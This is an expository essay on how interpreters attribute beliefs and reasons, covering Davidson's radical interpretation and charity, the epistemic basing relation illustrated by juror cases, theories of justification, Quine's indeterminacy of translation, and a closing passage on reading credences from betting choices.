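# Attributing beliefs and reasons by interpretation, and what this shows about justification

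## What an interpreter must find out to judge a belief justified

In the philosophy of mind and language, interpretation means using what an agent says and does to work out what the agent means, believes, wants and has reasons for. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave the best-known account of how an interpreter does this. He began with an extreme case, radical interpretation, in which the interpreter knows neither the speaker's language nor the speaker's beliefs. He argued that nobody could even start without charity, the assumption that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right. Epistemologists study knowledge and whether beliefs are justified, that is, held with adequate support. The two subjects meet whenever one person judges another's belief reasonable or unreasonable, because the person judging must first interpret the other to attribute the belief and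 the reasons for it.

In *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, Moore (2023) uses a case of two jurors, here called Ruth and Colin, to show the difference between having reasons for a belief and believing for those reasons. Ruth hears substantial evidence and comes to believe that the defendant is innocent. Colin hears the same evidence but stays undecided. Being superstitious, he then checks his horoscope, which tells him to see the best in people today, and he too comes to believe that the defendant is innocent. The defendant is in fact innocent, so both jurors' beliefs are true.

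To believe something is to take it to be true, and to desire something is to want it to be so. A reason for acting usually combines a belief and a desire. For example, Colin may vote to acquit because he wants innocent people to go free and believes that this man is innocent. On Moore's account, a reason for believing something typically consists of other beliefs that support it. Ruth's beliefs about the witnesses and the timings, for instance, together support her view of the defendant.

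Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that reason being why she did it. Suppose Colin also wants to be home by six, and sees that an acquittal would end the deliberations. He has another reason to vote as he does, but it may have played no part in his vote.

Beliefs allow the same gap. Colin has propositional justification for believing the man innocent, meaning that he has good reasons to believe it, which he heard in court. He had it even while he was undecided, since a person can have good reason to believe something without yet believing it. Ruth also has doxastic justification, meaning that she holds her belief because of her good reasons. Roderick Firth introduced the distinction in 1978, using "warrant" instead of "justification". Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* sets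 out the common definition, on which a doxastically justified belief requires sufficient reasons, the belief itself, and an appropriate connection between them.

Most epistemologists take that connection to be the basing relation, the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. The majority think the reason must cause or sustain the belief in the right way, while others require the believer to regard the reason as a good one. Either way, basing is generally thought necessary but not sufficient for a justified belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports.

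### Four questions about one juror

An interpreter who wants to know whether Colin is justified has four things to find out.

1. What does Colin believe?
2. What reasons does he have for believing it?
3. What is his operative reason, the one on which his belief in fact rests?
4. Is that reason good enough, given the use he makes of it?

It is tempting to let an answer to one of these stand in for an answer to the next, and it never quite does.

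The interpreter must first find out what Colin believes. The interpreter sees Colin vote for acquittal, but a juror who thinks that the man probably did it, and that the prosecution failed to prove it, would cast the same vote. So the interpreter can infer from the vote that Colin believes the man is innocent only if the interpreter has some idea of what Colin thinks a vote is for.

Suppose Colin does believe the man innocent. Ruth believes it too, so an interpreter can't tell from the belief alone what reasons either of them has. Knowing that Colin attended the trial doesn't prove much either, since he might have slept through the alibi witness's testimony. The interpreter must also look for reasons against the belief, which may come from outside the trial. Silva and Oliveira discuss a juror called Miss Stubborn, who reasons soundly from the trial evidence to a guilty verdict just after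 Sherlock Holmes, a known expert, has told her that the evidence doesn't support it. Holmes is wrong, but she has only her own, much less reliable, assessment as grounds for thinking so. Silva and Oliveira use the case to argue that evidence about the worth of one's evidence can affect whether one's belief is justified. An interpreter who had a perfect transcript of the trial but didn't know what Holmes told her would miss that evidence.

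An interpreter who knew all of Colin's reasons would still have to find out which of them he based his belief on. Sylvan (2016), in *Epistemic Reasons II*, contrasts a woman whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head with a man who expects to see an old friend again because of a message in a fortune cookie. The lesion explains the woman's beliefs, but it isn't her reason for them. The man, like Colin, does have a reason, though a poor one. Sylvan reviews three conditions that philosophers have proposed for an operative reason: the person has it in mind in some form, she treats it as a reason for the belief, and this explains (in the right way) why she holds the belief.

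An interpreter can't see any of that in a vote. Timing helps, because Colin was undecided until he opened the newspaper. It would help more to know what he would have believed if the horoscope had recommended suspicion. An interpreter might at least catch him reading a horoscope, but many bad bases for belief leave no such trace. In an example from Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, two students both have excellent results and both believe that they will get an A, Anna because of the results and Barry because he hopes so. Similarly, a juror who believed in a likeable defendant's innocence out of hope would look exactly like Ruth from the outside.

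Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, argues that a belief can be unjustified even when its operative reason is a good one, though many epistemologists have written as if it couldn't be. His example involves two jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, who both know that the accused had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper sees that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, and concludes that he is guilty. Miss Improper draws the same conclusion from the same facts, but she thinks they make guilt likely because of what she read in tea leaves. Both beliefs are based on the good evidence, but only Miss Proper's is justified.

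Turri has a case that avoids the objection that the tea leaves are just an extra, bad reason mixed in with the good ones. Two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both infer that the Spurs will win. One uses the ordinary rule that takes "if p then q" and "p" to "q". The other uses a rule that takes any two premises to any conclusion. Their premises are identical, but the man with the absurd rule is plainly not justified, so justification depends on how a person uses a reason as well as which reason it is.

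Turri also proposes, more radically, that a person has propositional justification for a belief because she has some way of coming to hold it that would make it doxastically justified. Her intellectual abilities thus help to explain what she has justification to believe. Not everyone accepts this, but if it is correct, the interpreter can't settle whether Colin had justification for believing the man innocent before considering his abilities, because the answer depends on how he could have used what he heard.

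### Why theories of justification call for different facts

Theories of justification disagree about what makes support adequate, and the facts an interpreter needs depend on which theory is right.

Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes two readings of this. Some internalists count as internal whatever the thinker can reach by reflection, while others count her mental life, whether or not she can reach it that way. On both readings, two people who are alike internally have justification to believe the same things. An internalist interpreter will therefore want to know what Ruth noticed at the trial, what she remembers and what she could cite if she stopped to think.

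The best-known case for internalism is Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having such a power. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to agree that Norman isn't justified. Amia Srinivasan has offered a case against internalism. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, but cannot say what gave him away. He is racist, and she had unconsciously picked up his cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and is justified in believing it. Neither Norman nor Nour can give a reason for their belief, yet both beliefs are true and reliably caused. The most obvious difference is that readers have all met people who are good at picking up social cues, but have never met a clairvoyant. Their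 verdicts may therefore depend on which ways of forming beliefs they think are reliable.

Reliabilists think justification depends entirely on whether a belief has a dependable cause. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, tried to explain our ordinary standards for calling beliefs justified, not to improve them. He proposed that a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. He left the required proportion vague, though it has to be well above half. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. If someone infers a belief from other beliefs, those must be justified too. So a reliabilist interpreter must find out how Colin formed his belief and how often horoscopes lead people to the truth, though Colin himself doesn't need to know the latter.

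The two theories lead to different judgments if, a year later, both jurors have forgotten the evidence and the horoscope and retain only the conviction that the man was innocent. They now have the same grounds available on reflection, so an internalist who counts only present grounds has to treat them alike. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman allow that even a belief with a disreputable origin may be justified in such a case, because the conscious quality of a recollection can itself support it. A reliabilist still counts the bad history of Colin's belief against it.

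Reliabilists also have difficulty deciding which process to count. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of a belief that comes from visual perception, from visual perception under favourable conditions, and from visual perception under favourable conditions at this very place and time. Colin's belief likewise came from reading, from following printed advice, and from following a horoscope about a criminal trial, and these have very different success rates. Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and Parameters*, argues that psychology can settle the choice, because the relevant type depends on the mental procedure that turns inputs into beliefs and on the psychological variables that systematically affect it. If he is right, there is a correct answer about which process to count, but an interpreter in a jury room has no access to it and will pick whatever description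 seems natural to her.

Approved-list reliabilism is a version of reliabilism that focuses on the interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes it as a theory of how ordinary people attribute justification. People form opinions about which processes are reliable in the actual world and build up mental lists of approved and disapproved ones. They call a belief justified if its source is on the approved list or strongly resembles something there. Imagine a duplicate of Ruth for whom a demon fabricates the trial and everything else she sees and hears. Internalists say that she is as justified as Ruth, while simple reliabilism implies that she isn't, since her senses constantly mislead her. Approved-list reliabilism accounts for the internalist verdict in another way. People call the duplicate's beliefs justified because seeing and hearing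 are on the approved list. They judge Norman's belief unjustified because clairvoyance resembles the disreputable powers on the other list, even though he is perfectly reliable in the story.

This is a plausible conjecture about how people judge. Some philosophers might go further and hold that a claim that someone's belief is justified is true when the process that formed the belief is on the speaker's own list. An interpreter whose list included horoscopes would then be saying something true in calling Colin justified, which most people will find hard to accept.

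Coherentists look instead at how well a belief fits the believer's other beliefs. Fit usually means logical consistency together with explanatory and inductive links (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentism in Epistemology*). C. I. Lewis compared it to agreeing testimonies in court, which together can support a verdict that none could support alone. On BonJour's later account, coherence also drops when a body of beliefs splits into parts with few connections, or contains anomalies that nothing else in it explains. A coherentist interpreter must therefore learn a lot about Colin that has nothing to do with the trial. On this view, his belief in the man's innocence is poorly justified if his astrology is isolated from everything else he thinks about evidence and courts, but it may be fairly well justified if astrology runs through his whole view of the world.

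This is an instance of a standard objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent, so coherence alone seems a poor guide to truth. Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. The basing relation is also a problem for coherentists. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz argue that people do not base their beliefs on facts about overall coherence, so if coherence were what justified beliefs, nobody's beliefs, including Ruth's, would be doxastically justified.

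Some of this disagreement may come from the word "justified" itself. Bradley (2025), in *Context-sensitive epistemic justification*, argues that context fixes hidden parameters in terms like "justified", and that this dissolves much of the dispute between internalists and their opponents. Interpreters would then not have to find the one correct standard, but they would still have to know which standard the context set when they called Colin unjustified.

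### What the interpreter supplies

The philosophers who invent these jurors don't have to interpret them, because they can stipulate the jurors' reasons, as Moore does in saying that the horoscope caused the juror's belief. An interpreter in a real jury room has two votes, some remarks and perhaps a folded newspaper, and she fills in the rest by projection. Projection means supplying background knowledge, goals, abilities or standards of reasoning that the evidence alone does not establish. The term is not a criticism here, since no one could interpret the jurors without some projection.

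Background knowledge is the easiest to overlook. Ruth says that the alibi witness convinced her. For that to be a good reason, she must also believe things she never mentions, such as that the witness had no motive to lie and that the clock in the bar was right. The interpreter credits her with these beliefs largely because they are the obvious things to believe, but assumes that Colin has no decent evidence that horoscopes work. Such assumptions can change whether a belief seems justified. Silva and Oliveira remark that nothing seems improper about Miss Improper once one supposes that she has sufficient evidence for trusting tea leaves.

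The interpreter also assumes that both jurors are trying to find out the truth about the defendant. But Colin's horoscope contained advice about how to treat people. In following it, he may be deciding to be generous without concluding anything about where anyone was that night. On that reading, he would still vote the same way, but he would be following a policy of giving the defendant the benefit of the doubt, and would have no belief in the defendant's innocence to assess.

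The interpreter also makes assumptions about abilities. He credits Ruth with following the evidence, though he saw only that she sat through it and reached the right answer. He blames Colin for neglecting reasons he had, which assumes that Colin could have put them together. Turri makes this assumption explicit in his example by stipulating that both women are "as capable as any other normal human adult" of the reasoning required. If Colin could not follow the testimony at all, and had no other competent way to reach the conclusion, then on Turri's view he lacked even propositional justification, and his fault was different from the one the interpreter found.

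She can check some of these assumptions by asking Ruth about the clock or quizzing Colin on the testimony. It is much less clear how she could check, by watching jurors, her standard that testimony is better evidence than horoscopes. An interpreter who trusted astrology would see the same votes and the same newspaper, and might well judge both jurors justified. When an interpreter concludes that an agent is justified, how much of that conclusion comes from the agent's behaviour, and how much from the interpreter?

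## Interpreting a speaker of an unknown language

Anyone who judges Ruth and Colin shares their language and hardly needs to ask what their words mean. Davidson's article "Radical Interpretation" (1973) considers an interpreter who lacks this advantage. When Kurt says "Es regnet", anyone who speaks German knows he has said that it is raining. Davidson asked what a person would have to know to understand Kurt, and how she could come to know it. She can watch him, listen to him and look at the weather, but she starts with no dictionary, no bilingual friend and no idea of what he believes.

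Davidson thought the problem also arises between speakers of the same language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes his remark that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign", and explains that on his view we merely have more and better information about the people we deal with often. Kurt's interpreter has to find evidence for what the jurors' interpreter takes for granted.

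### From "Es regnet" to a theory of German

The interpreter first finds out which sentences Kurt holds true, and when. Holding a sentence true means accepting it as true, which is already a psychological attitude, so Davidson doesn't start from bare sounds and movements. But the interpreter can often detect this attitude without knowing what the sentence means, from Kurt's tone, his nods and what he repeats unprompted, as long as she can assume that he isn't joking or lying. Suppose that at noon on Saturday Kurt holds "Es regnet" true, and it is raining near him. She finds that he also holds it true on other rainy days and rejects it on dry ones.

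The interpreter can't yet conclude that "Es regnet" means that it is raining. Whether Kurt accepts the sentence depends on both what it means in his language and what he believes about the weather. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, called holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces". If she knew either the meaning or the belief, she could work out the other, but she knows neither. Almost any meaning will fit if Kurt's beliefs are strange enough. "Es regnet" could mean that it is snowing, if Kurt always mistakes rain for snow.

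Davidson's solution is to hold belief steady while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about what is going on around him. If he is right about the weather, and he accepts the sentence when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't, the sentence is probably about rain. She checks other speakers and arrives at a generalisation: German speakers hold "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near them at that time. She treats this as support for a different claim:

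"Es regnet" is true when spoken by x at time t if and only if it is raining near x at time t.

The generalisation is about what people accept, while the second claim, known as a T-sentence, is about what makes the sentence true. She relies on charity to move from the first to the second. The generalisation will have exceptions, since Kurt may sleep through a storm or be sitting behind thick curtains. She therefore looks for the best fit rather than a perfect one.

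She then tests the result against more of Kurt's speech. If "Es regnet" meant that the street is wet, Kurt would still accept it just after a shower stopped, so she checks whether he does. If she has guessed that "nicht" expresses negation, she can predict that he will accept "Es regnet nicht" when the sky is clear. When a prediction fails, she can change her reading of "regnet" or "nicht", or decide that Kurt made a mistake.

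She can't learn German one sentence at a time, because it has no last sentence. Davidson, in *Truth and Meaning*, began from the widely shared demand that a theory of meaning explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. He found a model in the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown in the 1930s how to define truth for formal languages. A theory of this kind has a finite stock of axioms about words and about ways of combining them. A tiny one for German might contain these three:

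- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- A thing satisfies "ist weiss" if and only if it is white.
- A sentence made up of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the thing the name refers to satisfies the predicate.

Together, the axioms entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. One more axiom, that two sentences joined by "und" form a true sentence if and only if both are true, extends the theory to an unlimited number of longer sentences. The truth of a sentence like "Es regnet" varies with the occasion, so the theory has to mention the speaker and the time.

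Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth. He required the right-hand side of each T-sentence to translate the sentence on the left. Davidson couldn't do the same, because Kurt's interpreter is trying to work out a translation. He took the idea of truth for granted instead, and required only that the T-sentences be true.

This looks too weak, because snow is white and grass is green, so it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson replies that the interpreter tests a whole theory. A theory that connects "Schnee" with grass will give the wrong interpretation when a German speaker points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". The T-sentences are also meant to hold as laws, including in situations that never arise. If snow were grey, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even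 if grass were still green.

### Why the interpreter can't do without charity

Davidson later divided charity into two principles. Coherence requires the interpreter to find Kurt largely rational, meaning that his beliefs mostly fit together, he draws sensible conclusions from them, and he acts in ways that would get him what he wants. Correspondence requires her to find his beliefs largely true, above all his beliefs about his surroundings. Ludwig points out in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that the two principles need different defences.

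The case for coherence comes from what it is to have beliefs at all. We wouldn't say that someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless we thought he also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that desks are solid. If we imagine a person's attitudes becoming more and more incoherent, we reach a point where it is no longer clear that we are imagining an agent. So if Kurt seems to accept both "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" in one breath, the interpreter should suspect her reading of "nicht" before she concludes that he believes a contradiction. Coherence leaves room for ordinary irrationality, and even for mistakes in logic that are hard to spot. (How much room is a question for the experiments on reasoning discussed later.)

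Correspondence can't rest on the same ground, because a person could reason faultlessly and still be wrong about nearly everything around him. Davidson defended it as a condition of beginning to interpret. Unless the interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right, she can't connect his sentences with anything, so she can't identify his errors either. Davidson wrote that "charity is forced on us". He thought it meaningless to worry that charity might lead an interpreter into massive error, because "there are no mistakes to make" until she has matched up the two languages.

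Davidson gives three versions of the principle of charity: that speakers mostly agree with the interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and that their beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true. Ludwig argues that only the third is enough for interpretation. An interpreter who knows only that the sentences a speaker accepts are mostly true can't work out which truth goes with which sentence. But if the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, a belief that comes and goes with the rain is probably about the rain.

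Ludwig also objects that Davidson's defence of correspondence works only if we know in advance that an interpreter could correctly understand any speaker from this sort of evidence. Davidson thinks we do know this, because language is by nature a means of communication, so what people mean can't be hidden from others. Ludwig replies that communication requires much less. It is enough that people with similar concepts and beliefs about their surroundings can understand one another. He adds that a real interpreter isn't limited to the radical interpreter's resources. She knows that Kurt is a human being with eyes and ears like hers, so she can infer with some plausibility what he is likely to be thinking.

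This seems right. It makes little practical difference to the interpreter, who will assume that Kurt notices rain anyway, but it matters a good deal to Davidson, who wanted to show that any believer must be mostly right about the world and used this as an argument against scepticism.

The interpreter can't claim to have discovered that Kurt is reliable about rain, because she took "Es regnet" to be about rain in order to make him reliable. Her notes list many occasions on which he accepted the sentence and it was raining, and a reliabilist would want such a list to judge whether he is justified in believing that it is raining. But the list shows that he is good at detecting rain only if the sentence is about rain. If it were about snow, the same list would show that he is hopeless at detecting snow. She did discover that Kurt responds to rain very regularly, and she couldn't have interpreted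 the sentence if he had responded at random. But she relied on charity when she interpreted that regular response as a well-informed belief.

The notes also don't record how Kurt forms the belief. The interpreter would write down the same dates whether Kurt looked out of the window or relied on a knee that aches in wet weather. An internalist would want to know which it was and, if it was the knee, whether Kurt had any grounds for trusting it.

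### Ketches, yawls and martinis

Davidson's best example of interpretive charity involves two English speakers. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have a tall mast with a shorter one behind it, and they differ mainly in how far back the shorter mast stands. Your friend may not have seen the boat correctly, or he may use the word "yawl" for the boats you call ketches.

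On the first reading, your friend falsely believes that the boat is a yawl. His mistake is reasonable, and his belief justified, if he saw the boat at a bad angle and the mast really did seem to be at the very back, but not if he barely looked. On the second reading he believes, in your terms, that the boat is a ketch. That is true, and if he had a good view he is very likely justified too.

Davidson thought the second reading more plausible if the friend had good eyesight and a clear view. These are also what one would cite to show that someone's belief about a boat was justified. The interpreter first judges how well placed her friend was to get the answer right, and then uses that judgment to decide what he believes. She therefore answers part of the last of the four questions asked about Colin, whether the speaker's reason is good enough, before she answers the first, what the speaker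 believes, although it had seemed that an interpreter could take the questions in order.

The second reading still leaves an error, because your friend now seems to have a false belief about what other English speakers call a yawl. He may well be justified in that belief if he learned the word from an uncle who had it wrong. You could learn a lot by asking him where a yawl's short mast goes. If he puts it where a ketch has it, his mistake was about what the word means.

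Richard Grandy, in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), thought that charity puts too much weight on truth. In his example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party who has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who only wanted Paul to be right would credit him with a true belief about the man in the garden. It is much more natural to say that Paul has made a mistake about the man in front of him.

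Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. The interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that are related to one another and to the world as her own are, or would be in the agent's place. In Paul's place, she too would have taken the water for a martini, so she expects that he did.

Davidson can accept much of this. His instructions to the interpreter already allowed for what he called explicable error, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that his talk of maximising agreement is misleading, because the interpreter should attribute a false belief whenever what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable. The two principles still have different consequences for justification. Crude charity gives Paul a true belief that he has no grounds for, because he knows nothing about the garden. Humanity gives him a false belief, but he has some grounds for it, because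 he can see the glass. An interpreter who tries to attribute true beliefs may therefore attribute less justified ones than an interpreter who tries to make the speaker intelligible.

The principle of humanity has a drawback too. An interpreter who follows it expects Paul to think as she would, so if he weighs evidence by quite different standards, she will tend to attribute her own to him.

### Holism and the common cause

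Kurt's interpreter never attributes a belief or a meaning on its own. If she changes her reading of "nicht", she changes her reading of every sentence that contains it, and so of many of Kurt's beliefs. Her method therefore implies holism, the view that the content of any one belief or sentence depends on its place among many others.

Holism requires Kurt to have many other beliefs if he believes there is a gun in the drawer, but these mostly don't supply his reasons for believing it. He must believe that guns fire bullets and that drawers open to think about a gun in a drawer at all, but these beliefs are no evidence that this drawer has a gun in it. To find out why he thinks it does, the interpreter must still ask whether he saw the gun there, heard about it or dreamed it.

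Holism also leaves unexplained why a belief is about one thing rather than another. When it rains, drops drum on the roof, which makes Kurt's eardrums vibrate and his nerves fire, and he says "Es regnet." His words are correlated with every event in this causal chain, so the correlation alone doesn't explain why his belief is about the rain rather than his eardrums.

In essays from the 1980s onwards, Davidson answered with an idea he called triangulation. It requires two creatures who respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. When a child learns the word "table", the child and the adult both find tables similar, and the adult also finds the child's responses to tables similar. The causal chains running back from the child and the adult meet at the table. Likewise, the chains running back from Kurt and his interpreter meet at the rain, not at Kurt's eardrums. Davidson also thought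 that triangulation explains how a creature can have the idea of being wrong. If Kurt reacts to a garden sprinkler as he does to rain, and his companion sees only a sprinkler, there is a difference between how things seem to Kurt and how they are.

Triangulation probably doesn't narrow down what Kurt is thinking about enough. The two causal chains meet at the rain, but also at the falling of water and the passing of a cloud, and pointing won't separate these. Which of them Kurt is thinking about seems to depend on how he already sorts things into kinds, so he seems to need some thoughts before triangulation can give him any. Davidson accepted that two creatures can triangulate only if they find the same things similar, and he didn't claim to explain how thought begins. Even if Davidson was right, the interpreter learns from triangulation what Kurt's belief is about, but little about how well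 supported it is. For example, two people can respond to the same comet and to each other, and both take it as an omen without good evidence.

### When two interpretations fit equally well

W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher, imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without help. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit". A second linguist writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Whenever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so the speaker's behaviour fits both translations. The linguists can't settle the question by pointing at an ear and then a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the words they translate as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

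The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains a second argument, which Quine thought deeper. Suppose two theories of the world, A and B, agree about everything anyone could observe but differ about what can't be observed. Two linguists both believe A and find B too odd to accept. One takes the speaker to believe A, while the other takes him to believe B. Every observation fits both attributions.

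Noam Chomsky objected that all theories go beyond the evidence, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about physics. Quine replied that translation is worse off, because the choice between translations remains open even when we have settled on a complete theory of the physical world. His reply depends on his view that the physical facts that matter to meaning are facts about behaviour. Other critics thought Quine's conclusion absurd because it would also apply to one's own words, so nobody would know what they themselves meant by "rabbit".

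Davidson agreed that rival theories can fit a speaker equally well, but he didn't conclude that there is no such thing as meaning. He compared choosing between the theories to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. On this view, what Kurt means is whatever all the equally good theories have in common.

The comparison suggests a test for verdicts on justification. Whether "it is warmer than yesterday" is true doesn't depend on the temperature scale, unlike "it is 20 degrees", which can't be assessed without one. Similarly, a verdict that Kurt is justified should be safe to accept if it holds on every equally good interpretation of him.

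Many verdicts about whether a speaker's belief is justified stay the same under rival interpretations of his words. A speaker who sees a rabbit in good light has excellent evidence that there is a rabbit and equally good evidence that there is an undetached rabbit part, so his belief is justified whichever of these he believes.

Quine's second argument is more troublesome. Many philosophers think that the same observations support a simple theory more than a needlessly complicated one. If so, a speaker who believes the simple theory may be justified while one who believes the complicated theory isn't, and if there is no fact about which theory he believes, there may be no fact about whether his belief is justified. Davidson could reply that the two interpretations aren't equally good, because it would be uncharitable to attribute to the speaker an odd theory that he has no reason to prefer.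 That may well be right, but then the speaker counts as justified because the interpreter's principle of charity ruled out the interpretation on which he wasn't.

The yawl example can raise the same problem. Davidson held that when others think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts. A few questions about masts will usually settle the matter well enough. If they didn't, an interpreter could say that your friend had made a mistake about either the boat or the word, but it would make no sense to ask the interpreter whether your friend was justified in believing that the boat was a yawl.

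### What counts as evidence about a mind

How often such ties arise depends on what the interpreter may use to break them. Quine was the strictest, allowing his linguist only the speaker's dispositions to accept or reject sentences in response to various sensory stimulations. He held that whatever a sentence means must show in people's observable behavior.

Davidson also limited the evidence to what an observer could find out in public, but he allowed richer descriptions of it. His interpreter starts from Kurt's attitude of holding a sentence true, and connects it with the rain itself rather than with the stimulation of Kurt's skin and ears. In Davidson's later work, she also observes which of two sentences Kurt would rather have true. Davidson doubted that studying Kurt's brain could replace this kind of interpretation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains,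 he thought that standards of consistency and rationality govern our descriptions of minds but don't apply to physical events as such, so no strict laws can connect the mental with the physical. On his view, each of Kurt's beliefs is some physical event, but no law would let an interpreter infer the belief from a physical description of that event.

In a 1974 article also called "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined that we have all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including every detail of his brain and his history, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody could collect all this evidence, but Lewis was asking what makes the truth about Karl true, not how to discover it. He was also more optimistic than Quine or Davidson. If someone showed him two perfect but conflicting interpretations of Karl, he would take it as proof that we hadn't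 yet found all the constraints on interpretation. He later suggested that some things, such as whole rabbits, are more natural candidates for being meant than others, a constraint that would deal with Quine's rabbit example.

Daniel Dennett's evidence for attributing beliefs is success in prediction. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this with one another all the time, and also with chess computers. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict well and in detail this way really has beliefs. If two patterns of belief predict someone's behaviour equally well, he thinks there is no deeper fact about which is correct.

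Lewis's wider evidence has an advantage when the question is why someone holds a belief. Suppose two jurors would say and do the same things in every possible situation, but different processes in their heads led to their verdicts. Quine's linguist would have to treat them alike. An interpreter with Lewis's evidence could tell them apart, and since most epistemologists think that the reason for a belief must cause or sustain it, the difference could decide whether both are justified. Behaviour is still more informative than a single vote suggests, because Quine would have let the linguist use facts about dispositions, such as what Colin would have believed after a different horoscope.

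Lewis and Dennett both tell the interpreter to work out what the agent ought to believe. On Lewis's version of charity, Karl should turn out to believe roughly what we would have believed if we had had his life and his evidence. That comes very close to assuming that his beliefs are justified, so an interpreter who follows this rule and then reports that they are justified adds little to what she assumed. Her result is more informative when even the best available interpretation includes a belief that Karl should not have held, because she reached this verdict using a method that favours him, although she might still have missed some of his evidence.

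### Is there more to belief than interpretation?

Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. On this view, belief is something like a theoretical posit for making sense of what people say and do.

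Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, finds a "persistent bias" in Davidson's approach. Davidson consistently draws his views about the mind from considerations about language and interpretation, and one of his central views is that the mind depends on them. Ellis objects that Davidson assumes this dependence without proving it. Even if an interpreter can't attribute beliefs to Kurt without treating him as rational and mostly right, it doesn't follow that Kurt must be rational and mostly right to have beliefs. Similarly, an astronomer who can detect planets only by the wobble they cause in a star will find only heavy planets, but she would be wrong to conclude that planets are heavy by nature.

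Davidson's appeal to the public character of language isn't enough to answer this, for the reason Ludwig gives. A better reply starts from the concept of belief. We can say what a planet is without mentioning how we detect one: it is a large body that orbits a star. It is much harder to say what a belief is without mentioning its role in explaining what people say and do. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) Davidson suggested that we need the concept of belief to account for the difference between the sentences people hold true and the sentences that are true. Ludwig also observes that supposing a thing has beliefs is idle when this does nothing to make sense of its behavior. A belief that no possible interpretation could reveal would therefore be unlike an undetected planet, because it isn't clear what we would be supposing to exist.

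The reply is good, but it supports coherence better than correspondence. Given the reply, it is hard to imagine a believer whose beliefs have no rational connection with one another or with what he does, but a believer could still be rational and badly misinformed. The reply is also compatible with the view that, although we learn the concept of belief by interpreting people, beliefs themselves are inner states that cause behaviour and might sometimes fail to show in it. After all, Kurt doesn't need to observe himself in the rain to know that he thinks it is raining.

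If Davidson is right, an interpreter with the best possible account of Kurt can't have missed any of his beliefs or got one wrong, and if two accounts are equally good, a question about his justification may have no answer. If Davidson is wrong, the interpreter's account is only evidence of what Kurt believes, and he could have a good reason for a belief even if no interpreter would ever find that reason.

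## Reading evidence and belief from a bettor's choices

Kurt's interpreter could tell whether he accepted "Es regnet", but not how sure he was that it was raining. She needs to know how sure he is to find out what he treats as evidence. If learning that the barometer had fallen would make him more confident of rain, he treats a falling barometer as evidence of rain, even if he has never put it that way. She can estimate his confidence from the risks he is willing to take.

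Suppose someone offers Kurt a choice between 40 euros for certain and 100 euros if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and he doesn't mind which he gets. Let p be his subjective probability of rain, meaning his confidence that it will rain on a scale from 0 to 1. If a euro is worth the same to him in any weather, then 100p = 40, so p is 0.4.

Kurt will also pay up to 80 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, as long as the seller cancels the bet and refunds his money if the barometer doesn't fall tonight. He neither gains nor loses without a fall, so he need only consider the cases in which the barometer falls. In those cases he will pay at most 80 euros for 100 if it rains, so his probability of rain given a fall is 0.8. This is higher than 0.4, so given his own beliefs, a falling barometer supports rain.

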